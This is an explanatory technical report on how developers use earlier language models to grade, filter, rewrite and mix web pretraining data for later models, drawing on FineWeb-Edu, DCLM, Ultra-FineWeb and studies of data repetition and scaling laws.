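# Using language models to filter, rewrite and mix pretraining data for their successors

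## How earlier models came to prepare the training data of later ones

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a large language model. The model works through a huge body of text, predicting the next token at each step. A token is a word or part of one, about three quarters of an English word on average. After the model makes its predictions, the training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but most of its knowledge comes from the text its developers used for pretraining.

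Developers used to choose pretraining text with simple programs and hand-written rules. They now give much of the work to language models they already have, which grade, rewrite or sort the documents the next model will train on. This report calls the existing model the curator and the new one the student.

### From the web to a training set

Most pretraining text comes from web pages. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but many published datasets start from Common Crawl, a free archive of website snapshots started in 2007. Developers tend to treat how they process this text as a trade secret. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, publicly documented the process and trained more than 70 small models to find out which steps helped.

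An invented page makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose the crawler brings back this from a bakery's website:

> HOME | SHOP | CONTACT
>
> This site uses cookies.
>
> Why is my loaf flat? Usually the kitchen is too cold. Dough that doubles in 4 hours at 25 °C needs about 8 hours at 18 °C.
>
> PROVING BASKETS 20% OFF THIS WEEK

The first step is text extraction, in which a program pulls the words out of a web page's code and is meant to leave out the menus. Common Crawl supplies its own text-only version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in it. They ran a better extractor over the raw pages, and a model trained on the result scored clearly higher.

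Next, some rules remove adult sites, pages in other languages and pages full of repetition. Others remove clutter line by line, and these can be crude. One older rule deletes every line that lacks a closing punctuation mark, so it would delete the menu and the special offer from the bakery page. On one benchmark, it gave the biggest gain of any single rule in its set, but it also deleted about 30 percent of all tokens. FineWeb replaced it with a milder rule that drops a page only if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10 percent of tokens.

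The web also contains duplicate pages, and deduplication removes the extra copies. FineWeb uses MinHash, which cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words, computes 112 short fingerprints from them and sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if they match on all eight fingerprints in any group. Pages that share three-quarters of their five-word runs are matched with probability 1 − (1 − 0.75^8)^14, or about 77 percent, while pages that share half are matched about 5 percent of the time.

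The team got better results by deduplicating each snapshot separately than by removing duplicates across all 96 at once. Removing them across all snapshots cut up to 90 percent of the text from the oldest ones, and for a 2013 snapshot, a model trained on the remaining tenth did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online for years and so appear again in later snapshots. About 36 trillion tokens passed the first rules, 20 trillion remained after per-snapshot deduplication, and 15 trillion made up the final dataset.

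Preparing the data is worthwhile because much raw web text is boilerplate or gibberish that nobody will ever ask a model to produce, and training on things like cookie notices leaves fewer tokens for useful text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that unfiltered Common Crawl would eventually overtake the filtered versions it tested, but that this could take as many as 10^30 arithmetic operations of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25, so reaching the crossover could take up to about 26,000 times as much computation.

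### What a curator does with a page

On a bakery's web page, the advice about dough and the notice about browser cookies may both end in a full stop, so a rule based on punctuation can't be used to keep the advice and remove the notice. A language model can distinguish between them, and developers use that ability in several ways.

A model that curates pretraining data can score each page. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes two scales from 0 to 5 in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). One measures noise and the other information, because many messy pages are still useful. A bakery's web page, for example, might be half clutter and half usable facts with numbers in them. A developer can discard every page below some threshold, but Poolside discards only the clear noise, about a quarter of its web documents, and uses the score to rank the rest.

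Running a capable model over the whole web takes a lot of compute. Yandex, the Russian search company, estimates in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that a classifier with 8 billion parameters would have needed more than 200,000 GPU-hours to process its full corpus. So a large model usually labels a sample, and a much smaller model, called a quality classifier, learns to predict those labels and scores the rest.

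The curator can also rewrite the page, in which case it acts as a generator. Rephrasing means restating a document in another style or format while keeping its information. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tried prompts that ask for a table, a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The word-problem prompt might turn the bakery page into this:

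> A baker's dough doubles in 4 hours at 25 °C and in 8 hours at 18 °C. The kitchen is at 18 °C and the dough must be ready by 3 p.m. When should the baker start? The dough needs 8 hours, so the baker should start at 7 a.m.

The rewrite removes the special offer and adds a short piece of reasoning to a fact that had appeared among advertisements. Niklaus and colleagues trained most of their student models on equal parts of such rewrites and original web text (the mix-in data). Poolside's engineers warn that a task the generator cannot solve in one attempt leads to biased text, so they split such tasks into steps or use a stronger model.

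Finally, the developer has to choose the data mixture, which is the share of training tokens that comes from each domain or source. If how-to pages make up 10 percent of the crawl and the developer wants them at 5, the bakery page has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, however well it scored. For Llama 3, Meta used a classifier to find over-represented subjects, such as arts and entertainment, and reduced their share. The final mixture was roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. The existing language model contributes less to choosing the mixture than to filtering and rewriting. It can label documents by subject, but the evidence about which shares work best usually comes from proxy models, which are small models that developers train on different mixtures to predict how a large one would perform.

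### From imitating good texts to asking a model

The earliest quality classifiers measured only whether a page resembled a set of texts that people had already chosen. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web data with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points. The standard of quality therefore reflected the judgments of encyclopedia editors and Reddit voters. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the general method, which is to train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good texts from a large set of ordinary ones, then keep the fraction *k* of the ordinary pages that most resemble the good ones. If *k* is too small, there isn't enough text, and the new model has to be trained on the same pages repeatedly.

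Resemblance is a rough guide to usefulness. The bakery page reads nothing like an encyclopedia article, and a classifier of this kind might well reject it. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes how some developers allowed for this by sampling pages according to their scores, which let in some low-scoring pages and reduced the effect of the classifier's biases.

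Microsoft's phi models shifted attention from how closely a page resembled reference text to how useful it was for teaching. The first, phi-1, was a small code model trained on 6 billion tokens of web data chosen for "textbook quality", plus textbooks written by another model. The technique took its now familiar form with Phi-3 and Llama 3. As Penedo and colleagues describe it, a language model labels pages, and a classifier trained on those labels finds educational ones. They then used it openly to build FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token selection from FineWeb.

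Llama 3 is the most relevant example here because its own predecessor supplied the labels. Meta (2024) announced that "previous generations of Llama are surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data", and that it had therefore used Llama 2 to generate the training data for Llama 3's quality classifiers. According to the later paper, engineers collected cleaned web pages, described what they wanted from a good document, and instructed Llama 2's chat model to decide whether each page met the description. They then trained DistilRoberta, a far smaller model, on those decisions and used it to score the rest of the corpus. Similar classifiers, also trained on Llama 2's annotations, picked out pages containing code and mathematical reasoning.

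Meta's account of its data work gives no figure for how much using Llama 2 helped. The effect would be hard to estimate from the finished models, because between the two generations the corpus also grew from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, and the training compute of the largest model grew almost fiftyfold.

### Current practice

Since then the practice has become routine, and Alibaba's Qwen3 is the clearest example. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team used models from the previous generation, Qwen2.5, in preparing nearly every part of the new corpus. A version that can read images extracted text from PDF documents, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model cleaned it up, which added trillions of tokens. Qwen2.5 and its specialist versions for mathematics and code generated trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The team also labeled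 over 30 trillion tokens for educational value, subject and safety, and used those labels with small proxy models to tune the mixture document by document.

Yandex did something similar in 2026, and its report includes a rare direct comparison between curators. For selected parts of the corpus, the last stage of its web filter is an 8-billion-parameter model built on an earlier Yandex model. For pages rich in facts, the team trained classifiers of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on labels from the same large model. The two had similar accuracy but ranked pages very differently. The pages that the larger one rated highest brought the most consistent gains when added to the training corpus, and the smaller one had been rejecting good material. This is modest evidence that a better curator finds better data, but such evidence can easily mislead. In the same report, several ways of rewriting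 pages helped in short training runs, but the gains became indistinguishable from noise at larger scale or when the methods were combined.

Developers also use models from other organizations to prepare their training data. NVIDIA did all the rephrasing for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, and got 2.1 trillion new tokens from web pages it had previously judged not quite good enough to rephrase. Poolside tags its web pages with Propella, an open annotation model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how Arcee went further and left the curation of its pretraining data to another company, DatologyAI, which generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. This outside help complicates claims that models improve their successors, because a model trained on data prepared by a stronger outside model may only be catching up with it.

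DeepSeek is more wary of text written by models. Its report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes filtering out poor machine translation and text by less capable models. It calls such text "implicit duplication" because it mostly restates what the corpus already contains, and adds that it may do harm over a long training run. The baker's word problem is open to the same complaint, since it adds no fact about dough. But DeepSeek is also exploring ways to use models on its data, as a basis for large-scale synthetic text later. It objects to text from weak generators, which presumes that the quality of the generator matters.

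### The scaling law and the question of repetition

A formula helps to say what a curator could change. Researchers have found that the result of pretraining follows a fairly regular curve, a scaling law, whose best-known form Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. The first term is the loss added by having too small a model, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss added by having too little text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.

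The penalties shrink slowly. If b is 0.3, a round number for illustration, doubling the text cuts the second term by only 19 percent, and halving the term takes about ten times as much text. Developers keep adding text anyway. Meta estimated that training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens makes the best use of computing power, yet its own model of that size was still improving at 15 trillion tokens, the size of the FineWeb dataset, which was filtered from 96 snapshots of the web.

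Curation offers a way around the shortage. If it makes each token worth *m* ordinary ones, the second term becomes B/(mD)^b, so an *m* of 2 helps the student as much as doubling the data would. For a student of fixed size, however, no value of *m* can bring the loss below A/N^a + E. The loss also depends on the text used to measure it. When Yandex measured it on held-out documents from its training corpus, the resulting ranking of models agreed only 42 percent with their ranking on benchmarks, compared with 94 percent when measured on a selected set of code.

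Some of the gain comes only once, because text such as a cookie notice only needs to be deleted once. For the gain to repeat, a model trained on better data must also become better at preparing data, and that improvement must make the next model better. The second step is already in doubt, at least for rewriting, because Niklaus and colleagues found that generators above about 1 billion parameters brought almost no further benefit. Llama 2 prepared data for Llama 3, and Qwen2.5 for Qwen3, but in both cases the developers also trained on far more text, so the successors' higher scores don't show whether better data preparation keeps producing better models from one generation to the next.

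## Training a classifier to score documents as a large model would

FineWeb-Edu's filter, which is based on a language model's judgment, is unusually well documented because Penedo and colleagues released the prompt, the classifier and the student models they trained to test the filter. Other researchers have since used these materials to look for the filter's mistakes, and some have asked whether a stronger judge model would have helped.

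### Grading a sample and copying the grades

FineWeb-Edu starts by prompting a model to rate a page's educational value from 0 to 5 by adding up points. A page can reach 2 even if it mixes teaching material with other content or is disorganized. The third point requires a coherent introduction to ideas from a school curriculum. The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material. The model writes a short justification, then the total. The bakery page would probably get a 2, because its advice about cold dough comes between a menu and a special offer.

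The team tried several formats and found that adding up points worked better than asking for a single rating. They also told the model to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because it might otherwise have favored highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 pages picked at random from one Common Crawl snapshot. The model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so grading all of FineWeb this way would have taken about 2 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

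The team therefore used a quality classifier to grade the remaining pages. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for pages with similar meanings. A linear regression then learned how much weight to give each number when predicting the grade. The embedding model stayed fixed, so training took little compute.

The team trained the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and held back the other 50,000 to test it. On those, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82 percent at picking out pages that Llama had given at least a 3. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had scored that high with the share of all such pages that the classifier accepted. The test measures only agreement with Llama, so it can't show where Llama was wrong.

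Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. For comparison, the team spent about 80,000 GPU-hours training the small models it used to test its choices for FineWeb.

### Choosing a threshold

The developer must then choose the minimum score for keeping a page. With a threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent of FineWeb. A looser version with a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36 percent, according to Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*. The bakery page would probably appear only in the looser version.

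To choose a threshold, Penedo and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each candidate version and compared benchmark scores. A threshold of 3 gave the best average. Outside English, strict filters can quickly leave too little text. In the experiments for *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the top 10 percent of Arabic pages contained so few tokens that the team repeated them ten times.

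A longer run, on 350 billion tokens, confirmed the gain. The student scored 37 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33 percent for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. Guessing gets 25 percent, so the student's margin over guessing was 1.5 times the other model's. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the student scored 57 percent and the other model 46 percent. The student reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion to reach a similar score.

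The filter also made the student worse at predicting some kinds of text. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses the loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. With the filter, perplexity fell from 32 to 23 on research papers from arXiv and from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia's mathematics pages. But it rose from 14.5 to 18.3 on ordinary Common Crawl pages and from 24 to 30 on Reddit. The largest rise, from 247 to 575, was on a set of tweets in African American English. FineWeb-Edu has more pages about education and history than FineWeb and fewer about business, entertainment and travel. A developer whose users mostly want to chat about films might prefer FineWeb.

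### Learning from examples instead of grades

DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a benchmark in which teams train the same models on different datasets, so differences in their scores come from the data. Its organizers built a filtered dataset that became the main open alternative to FineWeb-Edu. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a classifier trained without grades. It uses fastText, a very fast program that represents a page by its words and pairs of neighboring words.

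The classifier learned to separate 200,000 good examples from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written by language models. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the team took the highest-scoring answer, provided it had at least five points and the question had at least three comments. DCLM keeps the 10 percent of web pages that the classifier scores highest.

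The choice of examples made a large difference. The team reports an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. With these examples, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0. With Wikipedia articles as the good examples and nothing else changed, it scored 35.7, and with an approximation of GPT-3's old reference texts it scored 37.5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the new examples have little resemblance to encyclopedias or books, since most are instructions or questions with answers. The bakery page is written as a question about why a loaf is flat, followed by an answer, so this classifier might rate it higher than Llama's scale does.

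In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu and DCLM by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of each. They also tried mixtures of the two, and 60 percent FineWeb-Edu with 40 percent DCLM worked best.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam answers in many subjects | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
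| ARC | School science answers | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science answers | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |

FineWeb-Edu does better on school subjects and DCLM on everyday situations, roughly as one would expect, since FineWeb-Edu's prompt was about school material and DCLM's examples were full of conversational answers. The differences are only a few points, and they don't hold everywhere. When the DCLM team trained students with 7 billion parameters on about 280 billion tokens, DCLM also scored higher on MMLU, 50.8 to 37.3. Part of the disagreement comes from the testing software. The DCLM team's two students did about equally well on MMLU under LightEval, which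 Ben Allal and colleagues used, but were nearly 10 points apart under LLM Foundry. The DCLM team thinks LLM Foundry gives the clearer signal for larger models. If so, the table may understate how well DCLM's filter works at the sizes developers care about.

### What the classifiers select

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple tested whether a classifier like DCLM's finds more text resembling the good examples it was trained on, and found that it mostly does not.

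Their argument begins with what such a classifier computes. If it has learned its task perfectly, it gives a document *x* the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of drawing that document from the good set and p_web(x) the probability of drawing it from the ordinary web. Only the ratio of the two affects the ranking. Suppose news reports make up 10 percent of both sets, while worked physics problems make up 2 percent of the good set and 0.1 percent of the web. A news report then scores 0.5 and a physics problem about 0.95. A strict filter would keep the physics and throw out the news, although the good set contains five times as much news as physics.

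To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several good sets. As they kept smaller fractions of the text, the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose. But for every good set except ARC-Easy itself, the models' loss on the good set first fell and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

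The team then divided one good set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring parts and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring ones. In effect, the classifier also filtered the good set, dropping the text that looked most like the ordinary web. This helped on benchmarks, probably because the parts that look like the web contain more of its noise. Students trained with a rival method, designed to reproduce the whole good set, predicted that set better but did worse on the benchmark, except when the good set consisted of the benchmark's own questions.

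Another of their experiments ran the selection twice. The team used a good set to select the top 20 percent of the web, then used that selection as the new good set to select the top 1 percent. A student trained on the final 1 percent scored 53.8 percent, against 50.1 for one trained on the 20 percent, so a filter can find better training text than the examples it learned from. The result does not establish that gains compound with repetition, because the second selection was also 20 times stricter, and some or all of the gain may come from that. A fairer test would compare the two rounds with a single round that kept 1 percent.

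Nait Saada and colleagues also ask whether the selected text is better in any general sense. They call one dataset cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts text from the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. This can happen because training is imperfect and models learn faster from some texts than from others. When the researchers made text dirtier by shuffling the words in some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed this test. The classifier's selections did not, and the researchers conclude that its scores mostly measure style and subject.

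FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from grades instead of two sets of text, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but its results look similar. The student trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted ordinary web pages worse than the one trained on FineWeb, so FineWeb-Edu isn't cleaner in this sense either.

### Wikipedia style and the score

If a classifier responds to style, restyling a page should change its score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They instructed it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from NVIDIA, which use the same embedding model but were trained on grades from different models.

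All three classifiers gave the rewrites higher scores. The average from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from NVIDIA's two rose slightly more. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages went from failing to passing a threshold of 3, which is a lot for a filter that keeps about 9 percent of its tokens. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined, including science. The paper warns that someone could restyle propaganda to get it past the filter and into a training set.

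Some of the increase may be deserved, because the scoring prompt gives credit for coherent writing and a rewrite can make a muddled page readable. Three people used the original instructions to grade each of 100 documents drawn from those whose scores had risen most. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, so the classifier had learned some of its overscoring from its teacher. But these documents were chosen because the classifier had overscored them, and its typical error is probably smaller. No student model was trained on the pages that passed the filter, so the study doesn't show how much harm such pages do.

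### Whether a better judge gives a better student

If the judge's grades are part of the problem, a stronger judge might help. A clean test would change only the grading model and keep the prompt, sample of pages, classifier, amount of text and student the same.

For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues had fifteen people grade 511 pages with FineWeb-Edu's instructions, three people to a page. They translated the pages into 35 European languages and measured how closely various language models' rankings matched the human ones. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters did much worse than the rest. Among the others, larger models were not reliably better, and Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters matched the human rankings more closely than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

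The differences shrank further when the team trained separate classifiers on the grades from Gemma, Llama and a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The classifiers' rankings correlated above 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. On average, their scores matched the human grades slightly better than the language models' grades did. But Gemma gave higher grades than Mistral, and Mistral gave higher grades than Llama, so a threshold of 3 would keep different amounts of text depending on the model. Ali and colleagues therefore keep a fixed percentage of pages.

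This suggests that a judge has to be competent, but that making it stronger than that adds little. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two rankings can be similar overall and still differ at the top, where the filter selects its documents. The team's main training runs don't resolve this, since they used only pages that satisfied the classifiers of all three judges. They do show that the method works outside English. Across 13 languages, students with 2 billion parameters scored 6.7 percent higher on average than students trained on text filtered by hand-written rules, even though their dataset had 16 percent fewer tokens. A looser setting kept 5 percent more text than the rules and still raised scores by 4.3 percent.

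The DCLM team also tested AskLLM, a method that scores pages without training a classifier, on a small scale with several language models. Each model is prompted to say whether a page is suitable for pretraining, and the probability of "yes" becomes the page's score. Filtering with the best of these models, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, raised the average over the 22 tests from 27.5 to 28.6. The fastText classifier, which only counts words and word pairs, raised it to 30.2. The language model surely interpreted the pages better, so the fault probably lies in the prompt, which works only if the model can recognize good training data. It may well be unable to.

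Yandex's larger classifier found better pages than its smaller one, but both were trained on the same judge's scores. Small classifiers may now be the bottleneck, because a simple regression may lose the finer distinctions that a stronger judge makes. In that case, better judges would matter only once developers could afford better classifiers. A compounding process would require students to improve because a stronger model did the grading, and none of these results shows that.

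Changing what the judge is asked to score has had clearer effects. Ben Allal and colleagues reused the FineWeb-Edu method for mathematics, with a Llama model as judge and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning at middle-school and high-school level. The strictest version of their dataset gave twice the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and six times the score on MATH, a harder set, compared with InfiMM-WebMath, an existing dataset built by a similar method with a different prompt. The team had also collected many more pages, so the prompt can't explain the whole gain. In code, a filter for educational and well-documented programs kept 23 percent of the C++ text and raised the score on C++ problems from 16.7 to 24.8.

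### Using training results to choose the examples

A developer can also measure how training on a text affects a model, instead of deciding what good text looks like. The MiniCPM team, which builds small models for phones and other devices, did this for the Ultra-FineWeb dataset, described in *MiniCPM4* (2025).

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, which is too much compute to use on every candidate set of examples. So the team trained one model of that size on 1.1 trillion tokens and reused it. For each test, they continued its training for another 10 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the candidate set, and measured how much its benchmark scores changed. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours.

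Text that helped became the good examples for a fastText classifier. These included pages that a language model had graded highly, textbooks, model-written lessons, and the same OpenHermes and Reddit material that DCLM uses. The pages that each version accepted and rejected then became training examples for the next. FastText also needs little compute for the final scoring: the team estimates that it can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU.

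Student models with 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on about 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.3 percent across nine benchmarks with FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with Ultra-FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb scored almost the same on MMLU. About two-fifths of Ultra-FineWeb's lead over FineWeb-Edu came from CommonsenseQA, where FineWeb-Edu had scored below FineWeb. So Ultra-FineWeb mostly recovered the performance lost through FineWeb-Edu's narrow focus on school material, much as mixing in DCLM did for SmolLM2.

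The classifier is retrained in a small loop, with each version preparing data for the next, so the effects could compound. The MiniCPM4 report gives scores only for the final dataset, so readers can't tell whether the later rounds improved it.

### Filtering lines and keeping more text

All of these filters accept or reject whole pages, which works poorly for pages like the bakery page. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, filtered individual lines instead. They had GPT-4o mini label every line in 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or as some kind of low-quality text, using labels it made up. They then pruned the resulting 547 labels and grouped them into eight kinds of unwanted text, such as navigation, promotion and legal notices. Afterwards, 86 percent of the lines counted as clean.

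A classifier trained on these labels then scored a sample of 10 billion tokens. At a lenient setting it removed 8 percent of the text, and at a strict one 25 percent. On the bakery page, it would probably delete the menu, the cookie notice and the special offer and leave the advice about dough. GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters were trained five times on each version of the sample. With either cleaned version, they reached the best HellaSwag score achieved on the original text in 32 percent less training. This is encouraging but narrow, since it comes from one benchmark and very small models. There was also no comparison with removing the same amount of text at random.

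Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM kept whole pages but filtered them less strictly. They combined DCLM's classifier with one trained mostly on model-written textbooks, and added a readability formula and a check for pages that break into an unusual number of tokens. Because good science and medical pages are often hard to read, they set different limits for different subjects. They also removed repeated passages. The resulting dataset, GneissWeb, keeps about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Models with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 2.73 points higher across 11 benchmarks when trained on GneissWeb than on FineWeb. The researchers wanted a dataset large enough for the long first stage of pretraining. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take more than 11 passes through FineWeb-Edu, but only one and a half through GneissWeb.

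## How much text to discard at a given compute budget

A strict filter raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it, which matters more the longer the developer plans to train. A run of 1 trillion tokens fits within FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion, so it can use the better text without repeating any, but a run as long as Llama 3's would have to repeat the same pages many times. Hugging Face chose FineWeb-Edu's threshold using far shorter runs, so it may not be right for a long one.

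Leo Gao reported in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. He suspected this was because the filter's score is only a proxy for quality, and a less reliable one the more strictly a developer selects on it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) instead attributed the problem to repetition, based on experiments with models that match images with captions. In training runs of 32 million samples, the top 10 to 20 percent of the data produced the best model and the top 40 percent produced the worst. At 640 million samples the order reversed, because the smaller set had been repeated too many times.

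### What a repeated token is worth

An epoch is one complete pass over a dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of repeating data by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on samples of C4, a cleaned set of web pages. Repeating data a few times worked almost as well as using new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

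Their formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repeats and simplifying gives

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats (epochs minus one). D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful, and it replaces D in the scaling law. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. The team fitted it to 182 of its runs and got 15.387756, so each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the last.

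For ten epochs of FineWeb-Edu, R is 9, and the formula gives 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−9/15.4)), or about 7.8 fresh epochs. Training on 13 trillion tokens therefore gives the benefit of about 10.2 trillion fresh ones. Four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 fresh epochs. Even endless repetition is equivalent to only 16.4, so FineWeb-Edu can never give the benefit of more than about 21 trillion fresh tokens.

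The formula has a known flaw, which is that repetition can stop helping but can never hurt. Real models overfit: they memorize details of their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and left runs with rising loss out of the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage into the scaling law as a separate term:

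L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E + P · R · N/U

Here D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and P is a fitted constant. The new term grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text, so a large model overfits a small dataset sooner. Given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the 2023 law is 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while under a fuller version of the new law it is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The team trained both models, and the second reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the first. They also repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, and overfitting began after about as many epochs as on FineWeb, so better text doesn't seem to tolerate more repetition.

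*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeats directly, by finding how much fresh text would have brought each model to the same loss. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this happened after about ten epochs. The 2023 formula puts it at about the 25th epoch.

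A model with 43 billion parameters would train on 300 tokens per parameter in ten epochs of FineWeb-Edu. By this measure, those ten epochs would be worth 5.5 fresh ones, not 7.8. The 5.5 figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest model behind the measurement had 361 million parameters. It is also probably too low, because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step and so makes memorizing harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent, though it made models slightly worse when no data was repeated.

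Some types of text also tolerate repetition better than others. In Chai and Xiong's tests, training for 16 epochs did more harm with code than with books. Showing a model the same batch of text several times in a row also did far more harm than showing it once per epoch.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of their data that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. Training on it for about two passes gave better benchmark scores than training on the unfiltered data. Deduplicating the data and repeating what was left four times did not help. They advised developers who were short of text to filter only noisy datasets.

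Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested much heavier repetition. Their larger dataset was a version of RefinedWeb, made up of web pages that pass a series of hand-written rules. The smaller was DCLM's filtered dataset, the tenth of those pages that DCLM's classifier scores highest. They trained one student on each dataset for the same number of tokens. In the largest comparison, the students had 12.6 billion parameters and trained for 252 billion tokens, which meant one pass through RefinedWeb or ten passes through a DCLM set a tenth the size.

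The student that saw the smaller set ten times scored higher on average across DCLM's 22 tests. This held across compute budgets that varied more than tenfold. The largest budget was about 1.9 × 10^22 operations, 1/2,000 of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

It depended on changing the weight decay. The table gives the average scores of the largest students on DCLM's text, all trained for 252 billion tokens:

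| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

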